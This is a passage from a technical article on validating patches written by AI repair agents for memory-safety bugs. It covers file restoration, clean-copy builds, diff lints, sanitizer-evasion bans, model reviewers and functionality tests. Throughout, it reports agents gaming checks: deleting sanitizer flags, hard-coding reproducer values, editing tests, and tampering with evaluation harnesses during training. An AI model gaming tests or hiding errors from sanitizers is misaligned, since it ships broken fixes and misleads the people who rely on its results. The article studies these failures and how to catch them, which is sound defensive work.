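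It is unknown how many bad patches the guards stop, because Iranmanesh and colleagues report no P2Patch runs without them. Out of 101 bugs, human reviewers rejected one patch when the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 when they used GPT-5.6-luna. These counts are only a hint, since the published figures do not separate forbidden file changes from other reasons for rejection.

Restoring source files can also leave old compiled code behind. Suppose the agent deletes `-fsanitize=address` from the Makefile and builds the program, and the loop then restores the Makefile and runs `make`. By default, `make` recompiles a file only if a file it depends on is newer than the compiled version, and many projects do not list the Makefile as a dependency. `make` then rebuilds nothing, and the loop replays the reproducer against a program with no sanitizer. A loop that restores files therefore has to delete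 all compiled output before it builds.

### The agent's own tests

Restoration also prevents false rejections. Le and colleagues found one involving a bug in Fiber, a Go web framework, where an agent's tests conflicted with the evaluator's. The agent fixed the root cause correctly, then rewrote an existing test to cover the new behaviour and imported a package that the test needed. The maintainers' fix had changed the same test and imported the same package.

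The evaluator added the maintainers' version with `git apply`, which looks for the original lines and replaces them. Two of the places it had to change no longer matched, so `git apply` made none of the changes. The evaluator recorded the test as failed, although it had never run. The agent's system prompt had asked it to add tests.

Such collisions appeared in up to about 32% of cases in one complete run, or roughly 36 of the 112 bugs. That is an upper limit on false rejections, because some of those patches may have been wrong anyway. The evaluator now restores the original version of every file that the developer's test changes before it adds the test. Le and colleagues also recommend recording a test that cannot be added as an evaluation fault, not a failed patch.

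They restore only the files that the developer's test changes. This prevents collisions, but a loop that relies on a project's existing tests should restore all of those tests. Le and colleagues note that several older benchmarks run the existing tests on the agent's modified copy of the project, where the agent may have edited or deleted some.

### Judging the permitted changes in a clean copy

The strongest method is to build and test the patch in a new container instead of repairing the agent's working directory. The loop takes the diff, drops every change the file rule forbids, applies the rest to a fresh copy of the vulnerable version, then builds and tests that copy. Leftover compiled files, altered environment variables and a replaced compiler stay in the agent's container.

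Tran and colleagues use the filtering half of this method in ExploreRepair. Their system handles bugs that come without a reproducer, so one of its agents writes a test that demonstrates the bug, repairs the code and reruns the test. The researchers prompt this agent to save its tests in recognisable test paths, and the evaluation framework uses those paths to exclude the tests from the diff it submits for judging. The agents can use the project's own tests throughout, but the researchers remove the benchmark's reproducers, reference patches and grading scripts from the containers.

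They do not measure how much difference the path filter makes. Because the filter depends on file names, a test that the agent saves under an ordinary source name goes into the submitted patch. A broad filter can also remove part of a correct fix. For example, a rule that drops any path containing "test" would drop a change to `src/attestation.c`. It is safer to match whole directory names and to take the list of test files from the project's build configuration, as with harnesses.

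Applying patches to a separate copy of the code does not enforce file limits unless the patches are also filtered. PatchAgent, an earlier repair system for C and C++, gives its model no shell and applies patches to a different copy from the one the model reads. But Le and colleagues list it among the systems that run the project's tests on the modified code, so a patch that edits a test can still change the result.

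For the length-byte program, the full procedure is:

1. Compare the agent's directory with a copy of the vulnerable version that the agent could not write to. Running `git diff` inside the agent's directory is unreliable, because it omits new files that Git is not yet tracking and any changes the agent has already committed.
2. Sort the changed paths with the edit scope. The change to `copy_field` stays, and the changes to the Makefile and the tests go.
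3. Start a new container from the original image, apply the remaining changes and build with the original Makefile.
4. Replay the reproducer and run the tests from copies that only the evaluator can reach.
5. If the patch passes, send maintainers the filtered diff, since that is the version the loop judged.

With this procedure, the patch that only removes the sanitizer becomes an empty diff, and the reproducer still crashes the program. Each verdict requires a full build, which can be slow for a large project. A loop can save time by letting the agent build incrementally in its own directory and using the clean copy only when the agent submits a finished patch.

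### Rejecting a diff or discarding part of it

A loop that finds a forbidden change can reject the whole diff, or drop that change and evaluate the rest. Every maintainer's fix in Le and colleagues' dataset came with changes to tests, so a loop that rejected any diff touching a test file would reject all 112 fixes, all of which are correct by the dataset's own checks. Restoring the test files and evaluating the rest of the diff would avoid these rejections.

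The figure is 100% because the researchers excluded any bug whose fix did not add or meaningfully change a test, so other collections will have a lower share. The agents' behaviour is better evidence of how many patches outright rejection would discard in practice. A collision can happen only if the agent has changed a test file, so in the run with the 32% rate, outright rejection would have discarded about a third of the patches before anyone checked whether they worked. A clear instruction would reduce that number, but adding a test with a fix is good practice, and agents tend to do it. The loop can keep the agent's tests in a separate file and offer them to the maintainers along with the patch.

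Dropping the change is also the better default for build files, but it can break a correct fix. Suppose the agent enlarges the buffers by raising `TITLE_MAX` in the Makefile and adjusts the C code to match. Without the Makefile change, the program may fail to build or may still crash, and the loop will reject the patch. The edit scope causes this false rejection, and a clean copy does not prevent it. The loop should record the changes it drops and report them to the agent. Otherwise the agent will see a crash that it cannot reproduce in its own directory, where the Makefile still has the higher value.

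## Checking the diff for hard-coded inputs and deleted code

Building in a clean copy does not catch the patch that returns early for n ≥ 90 or the patch that deletes the copy operation, because both edit only `copy_field`, which the agent is allowed to change. A patch lint checks the diff for such changes. It compares the patch with the reproducer, the old code and a list of constructs that can silence a sanitizer. These comparisons need no extra build, but confirming some flags requires a replay.

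### Constants copied from the reproducer

A patch that special-cases the reproducer has to recognise it, and the simplest way is to test for a value in the file. In the length-byte example, the reproducer's length byte is 90 and the special-case patch compares n with 90. A rule for this works as follows:

1. Collect values from the reproducer: integers of one, two and four bytes in both byte orders, numbers written as text, the lengths of the file and its fields, runs of printable characters, and the file's name. Add the size of the illegal access from the sanitizer report.
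2. Collect every literal on the patch's added lines. Expand macros and evaluate constant expressions, so that `90`, `0x5a`, `'Z'` and `45 * 2` all become the same number.
3. Flag any literal that equals a collected value or differs from it by one, since `n > 89` is the same test as `n >= 90`.
4. Drop the flag if the literal already appears in the function that the patch changes, or in the declarations that the function uses.
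5. Change the matching value in the reproducer and replay it.

In step 1, the rule should compare single-byte literals only with the input bytes that the crash depends on. A file of 1,000 random bytes contains about 98% of the 256 possible byte values, so comparing small literals with every byte would flag almost all of them. A given two-byte number turns up in such a file only about 3% of the time, and a four-byte match is hardly ever chance. To find the bytes that matter to the crash, the loop changes one byte at a time and checks whether the vulnerable program still crashes in the same way. Shrinking the reproducer first, which common fuzzers can do, leaves fewer bytes to try.

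Numbers in the sanitizer report can also cause false positives. In the example, AddressSanitizer reports an illegal write of 90 bytes and gives the size of the overrun buffer, 64. A rule that collected every number in the report would flag the correct fix, `n > 64`. Step 4 prevents this by exempting 64, which already appears in the declaration of `title`, but not 90, which appears nowhere in the program. The exemption has to stay narrow. If it covered the whole project, an agent's special case would often go undetected because the same number happened to occur in an unrelated file.

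Step 5 tests a suspected patch by changing the crashing input. When the loop changes the length byte from 90 to 89, both the vulnerable and patched programs crash, so the loop can reject the patch. The changed input is a valid test only if it crashes the vulnerable program. If the loop raises the byte to 91 without adding a byte of text, `copy_field` returns −1 because the file is cut short. Both versions then run without an error, so the result can't be used to judge the patch.

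A bad guard can still get past the matching, either because an agent intends it or through an unlucky guess. The guard `n > 80` stops the reproducer and contains no value from it, but lengths 65 to 80 still overflow. The loop can catch this by replaying the largest value that each new numeric guard lets through, whether or not the guard's literal matches a value in the reproducer. For `n > 80` that value is 80, which crashes, and for the correct fix it is 64, which does not. To do this, the loop needs to know which field of the input supplies the guarded variable. It can usually find the field for a simple length by printing the variable when the reproducer reaches the guard, then searching the file for that value. This often fails for a number that the program computes from several fields.

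Some special cases contain no literal. For example, agents in Zhong and colleagues' tests used call counters. A lint needs a separate rule to catch these, such as flagging any new variable that keeps its value between calls.

### Deleted and skipped code

A text diff doesn't reliably show what a patch removes, because a moved line appears as one deletion and one addition. The maintainers of findutils, a set of Unix file-search tools, fixed an out-of-bounds read by moving the statement `(*arg_ptr)++` below the line that crashed. A rule that counted deleted lines would flag this fix.

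Comparing syntax trees avoids the mistake. The lint parses the old and new versions of each changed function and counts the calls, branches, loops and assignments in each. The findutils fix leaves the counts unchanged. Deleting the copy in `copy_field` reduces the number of `memcpy` calls from one to zero. The lint should also list functions that the patch deletes or leaves without callers.

A patch can also stop code from running without deleting it. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) defines code removal to include deleting code, forcing a condition so that one branch always runs, and adding a return statement to a function body. To detect skipped code, the lint flags new conditions that are always true or always false and lists the existing calls that come after each new return.

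Rules of this kind are older than language-model agents. Around 2010 to 2015, researchers built tools that searched through thousands of small edits to a program and kept any that made its tests pass. Many of the surviving patches deleted functionality, so Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, to compare it with more sophisticated ones. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), Tan, Yoshida and colleagues then tried forbidding the suspicious edits.

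They inspected the patches of two such tools, GenProg and SPR, on a shared set of bugs in C programs. Of the patches that passed all the tests, 50 of GenProg's 53 and 28 of SPR's 40 were wrong. Every wrong patch had at least one of 14 simple features, such as a deleted if-statement or an inserted contradiction, while the correct patches, including the developers' own, had almost none. The exceptions were one bug in PHP and one in Python. From the features, Tan and colleagues drew up seven forbidden edits, which they called anti-patterns:

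- deleting a return, an exit, an assertion or a call to an error function;
- deleting an if-statement, a switch or a loop;
- deleting a statement that is alone in its block of straight-line code;
- deleting an assignment to a variable that a later if-statement tests;
- deleting an assignment that a loop's stopping condition depends on;
- inserting a return or goto anywhere but at the end of a block;
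- inserting a condition that is always true or always false.

They then built the seven rules into both tools and ran them on 86 bugs in 12 programs. On the four programs not used to derive the rules, SPR produced 54 patches instead of 87, and all 33 lost patches were wrong. This is weaker evidence that the rules are safe than it seems, because neither tool produced any correct patches for the rules to reject on those four programs.

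The results for all 12 programs include some correct patches:

| Tool | Wrong patches without the rules | With the rules | Correct patches without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 73 | 70 | 3 | 2 |
| SPR | 59 | 57 | 12 | 13 |

These figures count one patch per bug, the best that the tool found. The rules removed few wrong patches by this measure because a tool that is barred from one edit keeps searching and usually finds another wrong one. The same applies to a repair agent that retries after a rejection, so the share of wrong patches that a lint flags overstates how much it improves the final result. The rules sped up the search by a factor of about 1.4 for GenProg and 1.7 for SPR where the tool found the same patch with and without them.

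Later researchers tried the same rules on other tools' patches. In *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), the rules discarded up to 9.3% of the correct patches from the Java repair tool PraPR, but also moved more of the remaining correct patches to the top of its ranking. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports that the number of test-passing patches for 14 bugs fell from 67 to 29, without separating wrong patches from correct ones.

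The length-byte example shows why a team should not copy the 2016 list into a repair loop for memory-safety bugs. The table lists each rule's result for the patches that change C code.

| Patch | Copied constant | Deleted call | New early return | Tan and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early return if n is 90 or more | Flags | Passes | Flags | Rejects |
| Copy deleted | Passes | Flags | Passes | Accepts |
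| Guard in `parse_title` only | Passes | Passes | Flags | Rejects |
| Correct fix | Passes | Passes | Flags | Rejects |

The 2016 list rejects the correct fix because that fix adds a return in the middle of a block. It accepts the patch that deletes the `memcpy` because the call shares its block with two other statements and is not a return, a branch or an assignment. Tan and colleagues studied tools that repaired ordinary bugs, where a new early return usually skipped a failing check. But in a parser that uses a length field without checking it, an early return is often the whole fix.

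The early-return rule flags three of the four patches, including the correct one, so its flag is not a useful reason to reject a patch. A reviewer can still use it to see which calls the new return skips. The constant rule and the deletion rule each flag one wrong patch here and do not flag the correct one.

### Code that hides the error from the sanitizer

Some source edits leave the illegal access in place but stop the sanitizer from reporting it. A compiler attribute can exempt one function from the sanitizer's checks. A preprocessor condition can make the program behave differently in test builds, and a new signal handler can turn a crash into a normal exit. An edit can also run the faulty code in a new process, so that its crash does not end the program under test.

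DARPA's guide for the AI Cyber Challenge final gives the clearest written standard on such patches. It bans "unrealistic patches that hide an issue", such as repairing a double free, where a program frees the same memory twice, by removing every call to `free`. It also bans patches that make the program avoid sanitizer detection, including by starting a new process to escape the sanitizer or isolate the vulnerability. For Java, a patch may not add or change a Security Manager, a component that can refuse operations such as opening a file or running a command. A new one might block the attack while leaving the vulnerable code unchanged. Breaking these bans could disqualify a team, while breaking the file rules cost it only the points for one patch.

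Each ban translates into something that a lint can compare:

| Banned patch | What the lint compares | Sound change it might flag |
|---|---|---|
| Removing every call to `free` | Calls to `free` in the changed files, before and after | Removing the second of two frees |
| Avoiding sanitizer detection | New attributes, signal handlers and conditions on the build type | A handler that the program needs for another purpose |
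| Starting a new process | New calls that create processes | Moving a risky parser into a separate, restricted process |
| Adding or changing a Security Manager | New or changed references to that class | An update to one that the project already uses |

The check has to compare the patched code with the old version, because some projects already contain these constructs for good reasons. The process rule needs more thought outside a competition. Isolating a parser is a real defence that some projects choose, but it leaves the memory error in place, so a maintainer should decide whether to do it.

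A list of forbidden names will always miss some, so the loop should also check the compiled program. It builds the old and new versions with the sanitizer and confirms that every changed function that had sanitizer checks before the patch still has them. This works however the patch removed the checks. It won't detect a new process or a signal handler, so the loop still needs the list of names for those.

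Removing every `free` call stops a double free, and the program will still return the right output on every short test, but it will leak memory. AddressSanitizer can report leaks on Linux, though fuzzing set-ups sometimes turn that report off. A patching loop that does so has to rely on the count of `free` calls instead.

These rules probably reject few sound fixes, because a repair for a memory error rarely needs a new compiler attribute or a new process. There seems to be no published count of how often repair agents attempt such edits or how often sound fixes contain them.

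### The 13-argument bug in mruby

In the length-byte example the constant rule works well, but it can go wrong on CVE-2022-1276, the mruby bug that Shen and colleagues describe.

mruby compiles a Ruby program to bytecode and then runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. A call with 14 or fewer arguments passes them separately. With 15 or more, the compiler has to pack them into an array first. When a program assigns to a slice and also passes keyword arguments, the keywords and the assigned value take up two extra places, so the compiler should pack as soon as it has 13 ordinary arguments. One line of the compiler function `gen_assignment` uses that limit of 13, but the later condition that does the packing uses 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler therefore leaves them unpacked. The virtual machine counts 15, expects an array and treats an ordinary value as a pointer to one.

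The maintainers fixed the condition in the compiler. According to their *codegen.c* commit message, the compiler must pack the arguments "when n==13 too", because two more are coming. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, that the value is an array. That check stops the crash in string slice assignment, but the compiler still packs the arguments wrongly. If the first of the 13 arguments is an array, the check succeeds and the program treats that array's contents as the whole argument list. It then computes a wrong answer without reporting an error.

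Snyk's *Out-of-bounds Read Affecting mruby/mruby package* (2023) prints the full public reproducer, one line of Ruby with a list of 13 zeros and an empty set of keywords. The number 13 is not written in that line, so a constant rule that collects only written values will flag neither patch. A more thorough rule would also count repeated elements, since many bugs depend on the length of a list. That rule would match the 13 zeros to the 13 in the maintainers' condition and flag their correct patch, but it would pass the agent's patch, which compares a type and contains no number.

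The exemption for existing literals removes the false flag, because `gen_assignment` already contained a 13. Replaying a changed input would not have shown whether the flag was right. According to Shen and colleagues, a list of 12 needs no packing and a list of 14 already triggered packing, so the vulnerable program should run normally on both. The bug occurs only at 13, and a sound fix has to mention that value. A loop that rejected every flagged patch without requiring a crash to confirm the flag would have discarded the maintainers' fix.

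The deletion rule does not help either, because neither patch removes a call. A rule that flags any patch to a function in the crash trace would catch the agent's patch, but it would flag most other patches too. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of the patches from OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a function in the trace. Even on the 92 bugs that maintainers had fixed outside the trace, 64% of the agent's patches did so. Maintainers often edit those functions too, so a patch's location justifies closer review but is too weak a reason to reject it.

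### Language-model reviewers

A diff doesn't show whether 64 is the limit that the file format sets, or whether the fault behind a crash lies in another file. A language model can check both if it can read the whole project and its documentation. But its opinion alone is unreliable, as Zhong and colleagues showed when they tested monitors on SWE-bench. A better approach is to require the model to prove each claim that a patch is gamed.

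Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, built such a reviewer for general coding benchmarks. It examines solutions that have already passed a benchmark's tests:

1. An audit agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the solution under review, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
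3. It reads the solution's diff. It looks for code that the tests never run, hard-coded expected values, special cases for tested inputs, code that detects a test environment, changes to the test harness, and stubs that only look like a working feature. It also looks for ordinary defects.
4. For each suspicion it writes a test, which must fail on the solution and pass on the reference.
5. A separate reviewer agent reads the test and discards it if it demands something that the task never asked for.

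The system refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 passing solutions from frontier models. In one refuted solution, the task's test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another, so the agent's code cut the end off the compressed data, leaving an invalid file. A literal-matching rule would miss this because the diff deletes no call and contains no value from the test, but anyone who reads the line can see what is wrong with it.

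Step 4 keeps correct patches from being flagged as wrong, at least where the reference is right. Yao and colleagues contrast it with an earlier tool, PatchDiff, which looks for any difference in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference. Reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as wrong. They could not judge most of the others either way, because two correct solutions may differ wherever the task leaves a choice open.

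A newly found vulnerability has no reference fix, so a repair loop cannot copy this step exactly, but the reviewer can test claims about the vulnerability without one. If it suspects that `parse_author` can still overflow, it can write an author record with n = 90 and run the program on it, and the sanitizer will confirm or refute the suspicion. Claims about lost functionality are harder to settle. The reviewer can supply a valid file that the old program parses and the patched one rejects, but someone still has to decide whether the rejection is part of the repair.

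The method is expensive because each audit involves many builds and test runs. Yao and colleagues' cheaper version audits a random sample of solutions and replays every confirmed test on all other solutions to the same task. On three of their five benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the faults for 15.4% of the cost. A repair loop can also save money by replaying each confirmed counterexample on every later attempt at the same bug.

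The reviewer should see the diff without the agent's comments and summary. If the agent commented that the format allows 89 bytes, `n >= 90` would look reasonable. The reviewer should check the limit against the format's documentation.

### What the session log adds

The diff records only the changes an agent submitted, while the session log also records the commands it ran, the files it opened and the edits it later undid. If the agent printed the reproducer's bytes immediately before writing `n >= 90`, a reviewer has reason to check where the 90 came from. If the agent switched off the sanitizer and later restored it, the diff contains no trace of this, but a reviewer can tell from the log that some of the test results are worthless.

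In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reviewed logs of a coding model's runs during training. Even though the researchers had removed later commits from each project's history and cut off network access where the task did not need it, the model fitted its code to visible tests in 30% of runs and tampered with the evaluation harness in about 8%. These runs passed 52% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% overall. The model retrieved an existing solution in only 4% of runs, and those passed 72% of the time. A lint would not flag these runs, because a copied solution can be a good patch, and copying is mainly a problem for benchmarks.

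The Qwen Team then penalised the flagged behaviour during training. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs that triggered the monitor fell from 38% to 1.3%. The team counted as cheating whatever the monitor flagged, so the experiment gives no false-flag rate. The share may also have fallen partly because the model learned to avoid the listed patterns, though the team kept adding patterns as a second model found new ones.

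Comparisons with human judgement suggest caution in relying on a language model to flag cheating. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used session logs in which a language model had labelled each sentence-length segment as cheating or not. Measured against human labels, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of cheating it finds, was 0.784. If those two shares were equal, about 22% of the flags would be wrong and the model would miss about 22% of the cheating. Meek and colleagues also had to filter the labels again for one experiment, because some flagged segments only discussed a cheat and a few went on to reject it.

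A loop that reads logs should act on the agent's commands and edits rather than on its reasoning. An agent that considers special-casing n = 90 but writes the correct fix has done nothing wrong, and a monitor that flags the thought will reject a good patch. Logs are most useful for deciding which patches a person should read first.

### How often the rules flag sound fixes

Sound repairs of memory-safety bugs often delete code or add limits, so these rules will flag some of them. Shen and colleagues show a repair to OpenEXR, a library for image files, in which the maintainers added a boundary check with an error message. Some maintainers delete an unsafe feature because nobody uses it.

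No one appears to have published how often any of these rules wrongly flags maintainers' own fixes for memory-safety bugs. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who found the suspicious features in the correct patches for only two bugs. But they chose those features because the features separated correct from incorrect patches in the same set, and few of the bugs were the kind fixed by adding a bounds check. The 9.3% loss for PraPR comes from tool-written patches to Java programs.

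A team can easily measure the rate itself, since the static rules need only the old and new source and, for constants, the reproducer. ARVO supplies these for thousands of bugs. The measurement needs two corrections. Some of the fixes that ARVO records are wrong, so a flag on one of them may be right. Shen and colleagues also found that many security commits contain changes unrelated to the vulnerability, so a deletion rule run on the whole commit will flag cleanup that an agent's patch would not include. They remove those changes by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred commits.

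Until someone publishes such a count, the evidence supports rejecting a patch automatically only when a changed input crashes the patched program, a function has lost its sanitizer checks, or a condition is always true or always false. A deleted call or a matching constant without a crash should send the patch to further tests or a reviewer.

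## Requiring functionality tests

Running the program on valid input usually shows whether a patch that deletes code is gamed, which is often unclear from the diff alone. Deleting a `memcpy` can be a sign of gaming, but deleting a `free` can be the whole fix. A patch that deletes the copy in `copy_field`, for example, leaves every title blank, so a test that reads a title back will catch it.

A functionality test needs a valid input and an expected result. Valid inputs are usually easy to find, but expected results can be harder to get because some of their sources don't exist yet for a newly found bug.

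| Kind of test | Where the expected result comes from | Available for a new bug? |
|---|---|---|
| The project's existing tests | Developers, before anyone knew of the bug | Yes, if the project has any |
| New tests written for the task | A person or model who reads the code and documentation | Yes |
| Developer's tests | The maintainers, in the same commit as their fix | No |
| Differential testing against the old program | The vulnerable program's output | Yes |
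| Differential testing against a reference fix | The fixed program's output | No |

Reusing a project's existing tests saves work, but their quality varies. Gatti Pinheiro (2026) built a benchmark from 20 vulnerabilities in 18 Python projects for *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. Some projects had few tests and others had thousands, and some tests needed a database or a network connection.

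Developers' tests are often missing even for old bugs. For *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for public tests that trigger the vulnerability in 1,000 Go, JavaScript and Python cases, starting with the tests that maintainers had committed alongside their fixes. They found such tests for 442 cases and got 192 to work, spending up to two hours on each.

### Writing new tests

Many of the fixes came without tests, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write security tests from the advisory, the old code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. A new bug has no fixed version, but a team can still check a functionality test by running it on the vulnerable program with the sanitizer on. The program should pass, because the test's input is valid. If it fails, either the expected result is wrong or the input triggers the bug.

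The most useful inputs are valid ones close to the limit the patch enforces. Suppose an agent writes `n >= 64` in `copy_field` instead of `n > 64`. The patch blocks every overflow, but it also refuses a 64-byte title, which the format allows. Only a test with a title of exactly 64 bytes will fail. Someone other than the patching agent should write these tests, preferably before the patch exists, because an agent that has misread the limit as 63 may write a test that expects the same wrong limit.

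*ContraFix* (2026), a paper on a repair agent of the same name, describes a real mistake of this kind in openjpeg, an image library. The header of a PNM image gives the width, height and largest pixel value, and a legal file may put them on one line or several. To block the malicious file, the agent made the program reject any header whose three values were not all on the current line. This stopped the crash but also broke support for legal multi-line headers. A test suite whose sample images all had single-line headers would not have caught the mistake.

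### Comparing the program before and after the patch

Differential testing avoids writing expected results by hand. It runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. For a new bug, the two versions are the vulnerable program and the patched one:

1. Collect inputs from the project's sample files and from the fuzzer's corpus, the set of inputs that the fuzzer saved because they reached new code.
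2. Run them on the vulnerable program with the sanitizer on, and discard any that trigger an error. The old output for those inputs is no guide to the right one.
3. Run the remaining inputs twice on the vulnerable program and ignore whatever differs between the two runs, such as timestamps and memory addresses.
4. Run them on the patched program and report any other difference in the exit code or the output.

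In the length-byte example, 65 lengths are valid (0 to 64). The correct fix doesn't change the result for any of them. Deleting the copy changes it for the 64 lengths above zero, and the guard `n >= 64` changes it for one. The special case for n ≥ 90 and the guard in `parse_title` don't change the result for any valid record, so differential testing can't detect either patch.

The loop also needs a command-line tool, or a short program, that prints the parsed data so that there is output to compare. Fuzzing harnesses usually parse an input and discard the result, so replaying a corpus through the harness would miss the blank titles.

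Comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one also misses wrong answers that both give. With the agent's patch, mruby still gives a wrong answer when the first of the 13 arguments is an array. The unpatched version should give the same answer, so the comparison would find no difference. A comparison with the maintainers' fix would expose the error.

A reference fix therefore makes differential testing stronger, and Meta uses one in AutoPatchBench. Comparing patches with a reference fix also causes false alarms, as PatchDiff did, because two correct fixes can treat bad input differently. For a record with n = 90, one fix might return an error and another might cut the title to 64 bytes.

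A patched program can legitimately behave differently from the vulnerable one. For example, a maintainer may decide that the program should now reject a malformed file it used to accept harmlessly. A team should therefore treat a difference on a known valid file as a failure, and have someone review differences on fuzzer-generated inputs.

### Three models and four checks

The best evidence on how much existing tests add to a reproducer comes from Le and colleagues. Their 112 bugs come from 84 open-source projects: 25 in C and C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They check each patch in four stages:

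1. Build the project with the patch.
2. Replay the reproducer.
3. Run the tests that existed before the fix.
4. Add the developer's test and run the suite again.

A bug entered the dataset only if the maintainers' patch passed all four stages. The researchers then ran the OpenCode agent on every bug with each of three Claude models. The agent received the build and test scripts but not the reproducer.

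| Model | Passed the reproducer | Passed existing tests | Passed the developer's test | Passed the reproducer but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

The newer models were better at stopping the crash and at passing the developer's test, although Opus 4.7 still failed the developer's test on 39% of the bugs. The models did about equally well on the existing tests. Only six of Opus 4.7's 112 patches failed the existing tests, so those tests caught at most six of the 33 patches that stopped the crash but failed the developer's test. For Sonnet 4.0, they caught at most three of 38 such patches.

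The gap was wider for C and C++, where most memory-safety bugs occur. Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the crash for 23 of the 25 bugs but passed the developer's test for only nine. Three patches failed the existing tests.

Some of the 33 patches may be correct. Le and colleagues treat the rate at which patches pass the developer's test as a lower bound on patch quality, because the test checks for the maintainers' design as well as the repair. They ran each model once, and they chose bugs whose fixes came with tests, which probably favours well-maintained projects. Existing tests may be worse in other projects.

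### Why existing tests separate so little

The vulnerable program already passes its existing tests, except any that were failing before the patch. A patch that did nothing would get the same results, so a pass rate of 95% indicates at most that the patch hasn't broken anything the developers thought to test. The bug could still be there.

Those tests also tend to miss inputs near the bug. If a developer had tested a title longer than 64 bytes, someone would probably have found the overflow. The patch adds a condition on that kind of input, and most of the suite either never runs the new branch or runs it only with ordinary values.

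When Le and colleagues left the build and test scripts out of Sonnet 4.0's prompt, its patches passed the existing tests at the same overall rate, 97.3%. This gives little support to the idea that the pass rate is high only because the agents ran the tests themselves and revised their patches until they passed, although the agent could still have worked out how to run the tests.

Choosing tests close to the patched code helps somewhat. Wei and colleagues did this for the 230 vulnerabilities they could run, selecting existing tests that sit beside the patched files or depend on them. They gave the vulnerable functions to three agents and to ten language models that had a single attempt each. The 13 systems produced 638 patches that stopped the exploit, and the selected tests rejected 81 of them (13%). The rejection rate was 24% for Python, 15% for JavaScript and 4% for Go. Similarly, nearly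 every Go patch in Le and colleagues' experiments passed the existing tests.

The 13% suggests that running nearby tests is worthwhile, but it is not a false rejection rate or a count of bad patches caught, because Wei and colleagues did not check by hand which of the 81 were wrong. Go's figure may be low because its tests are weak or because agents break less in Go.

### A range of numbers and a login cache

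PHP's `range()` returns a list of the values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or characters. PHP also gives each data type a number. To decide how to count, the vulnerable code added the type numbers of the two arguments and treated both as strings if the total was at least that of two strings. But a type numbered below string paired with one numbered above it can reach the same total. When that happened, PHP read a non-string value as a string and crashed.

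The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types, so that mixed arguments go to the numeric code. Le and colleagues compare this fix with an overly defensive patch that leaves the sum alone and raises an error just before the string access. For `range(9.9, '0')`, PHP should convert the string to a number and count down from 9.9. Both patches pass the existing tests, but the defensive one fails the developer's test, which compares the output with the exact expected list.

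A team could have written that test without seeing the maintainers' fix, because PHP's documentation allows calls that mix numbers and numeric strings. It is less clear whether differential testing would have found the problem. Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, but the title of the PHP bug report they cite has `range(9.9, '0')`. If the title is right, the vulnerable program crashes on that call and has no output to compare, and the developer's test is the reproducer with an expected answer added. A replay that checks only for a crash would count the error message as a success.

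Wei and colleagues describe a case in which a functionality test caught a worse mistake. CVE-2022-46146 affects exporter-toolkit, a Go library from the Prometheus monitoring project that checks users' passwords. Checking a password against its stored hash is slow by design, so the library caches the results. It looked up each result using a string that joined the username, the stored hash and the submitted password with no separator. Two different logins can produce the same string, just as "ab" and "c" join to give "abc", and so do "a" and "bc". An attacker could therefore craft a username and password that planted a false result in the cache.

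The maintainers' fix puts a colon between the parts of the string and adds a further check before granting access. The model's patch removed the submitted password from the string. This blocked the crafted login, so the patch passed the security test, but the library now stored one answer per user, regardless of the password entered.

The patch failed an existing test that logs in as `alice` with the right password and expects success, then tries a wrong password and expects a refusal. With the patch, the second login would reuse the first one's success. If the wrong password came first, the right one would be refused. Wei and colleagues say the patch disrupts normal logins. It also allows a simpler attack than the original, since any password works once the real user has logged in.

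The test rejected the patch because it included a login that should fail. A test that only checked that `alice` could log in would have accepted the patch. Functionality tests should therefore include requests the program is meant to refuse.

### How often patches change what the program does

Manual review finds many patches that stop the attack but change valid behaviour. The ContraFix paper tested its agent on SEC-Bench, a benchmark of 200 C and C++ vulnerabilities with sanitizer reports. Two software-engineering researchers then reviewed every passing patch from ContraFix and a rival agent, AgenticRepair. They did not know which agent had written each patch, but they could see the maintainers' fix. They agreed on 84.8% of the labels before discussing the rest.

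| Agent | Patches that passed | Correct | Incomplete, or fitted to the reproducer | Broke valid behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraFix with GPT-5-mini | 184 | 107 (58.2%) | 44 (23.9%) | 33 (17.9%) |
| AgenticRepair with GPT-5.2 | 150 | 47 (31.3%) | 22 (14.7%) | 81 (54.0%) |

The right-hand column shows roughly the most that functionality tests could have removed from each set. For AgenticRepair, that is more than half of the patches that passed. Its patches averaged 2.2 times as many separate edits as ContraFix's, which may explain part of the difference. It is unclear how many of these 114 patches the projects' own tests would have caught because, according to Le and colleagues, SEC-Bench uses only the reproducer to evaluate patches.

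A single extra line in a patch can break functionality. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes several agents that correctly added a null check but also inserted an early return, so the function skipped work it should still have done.

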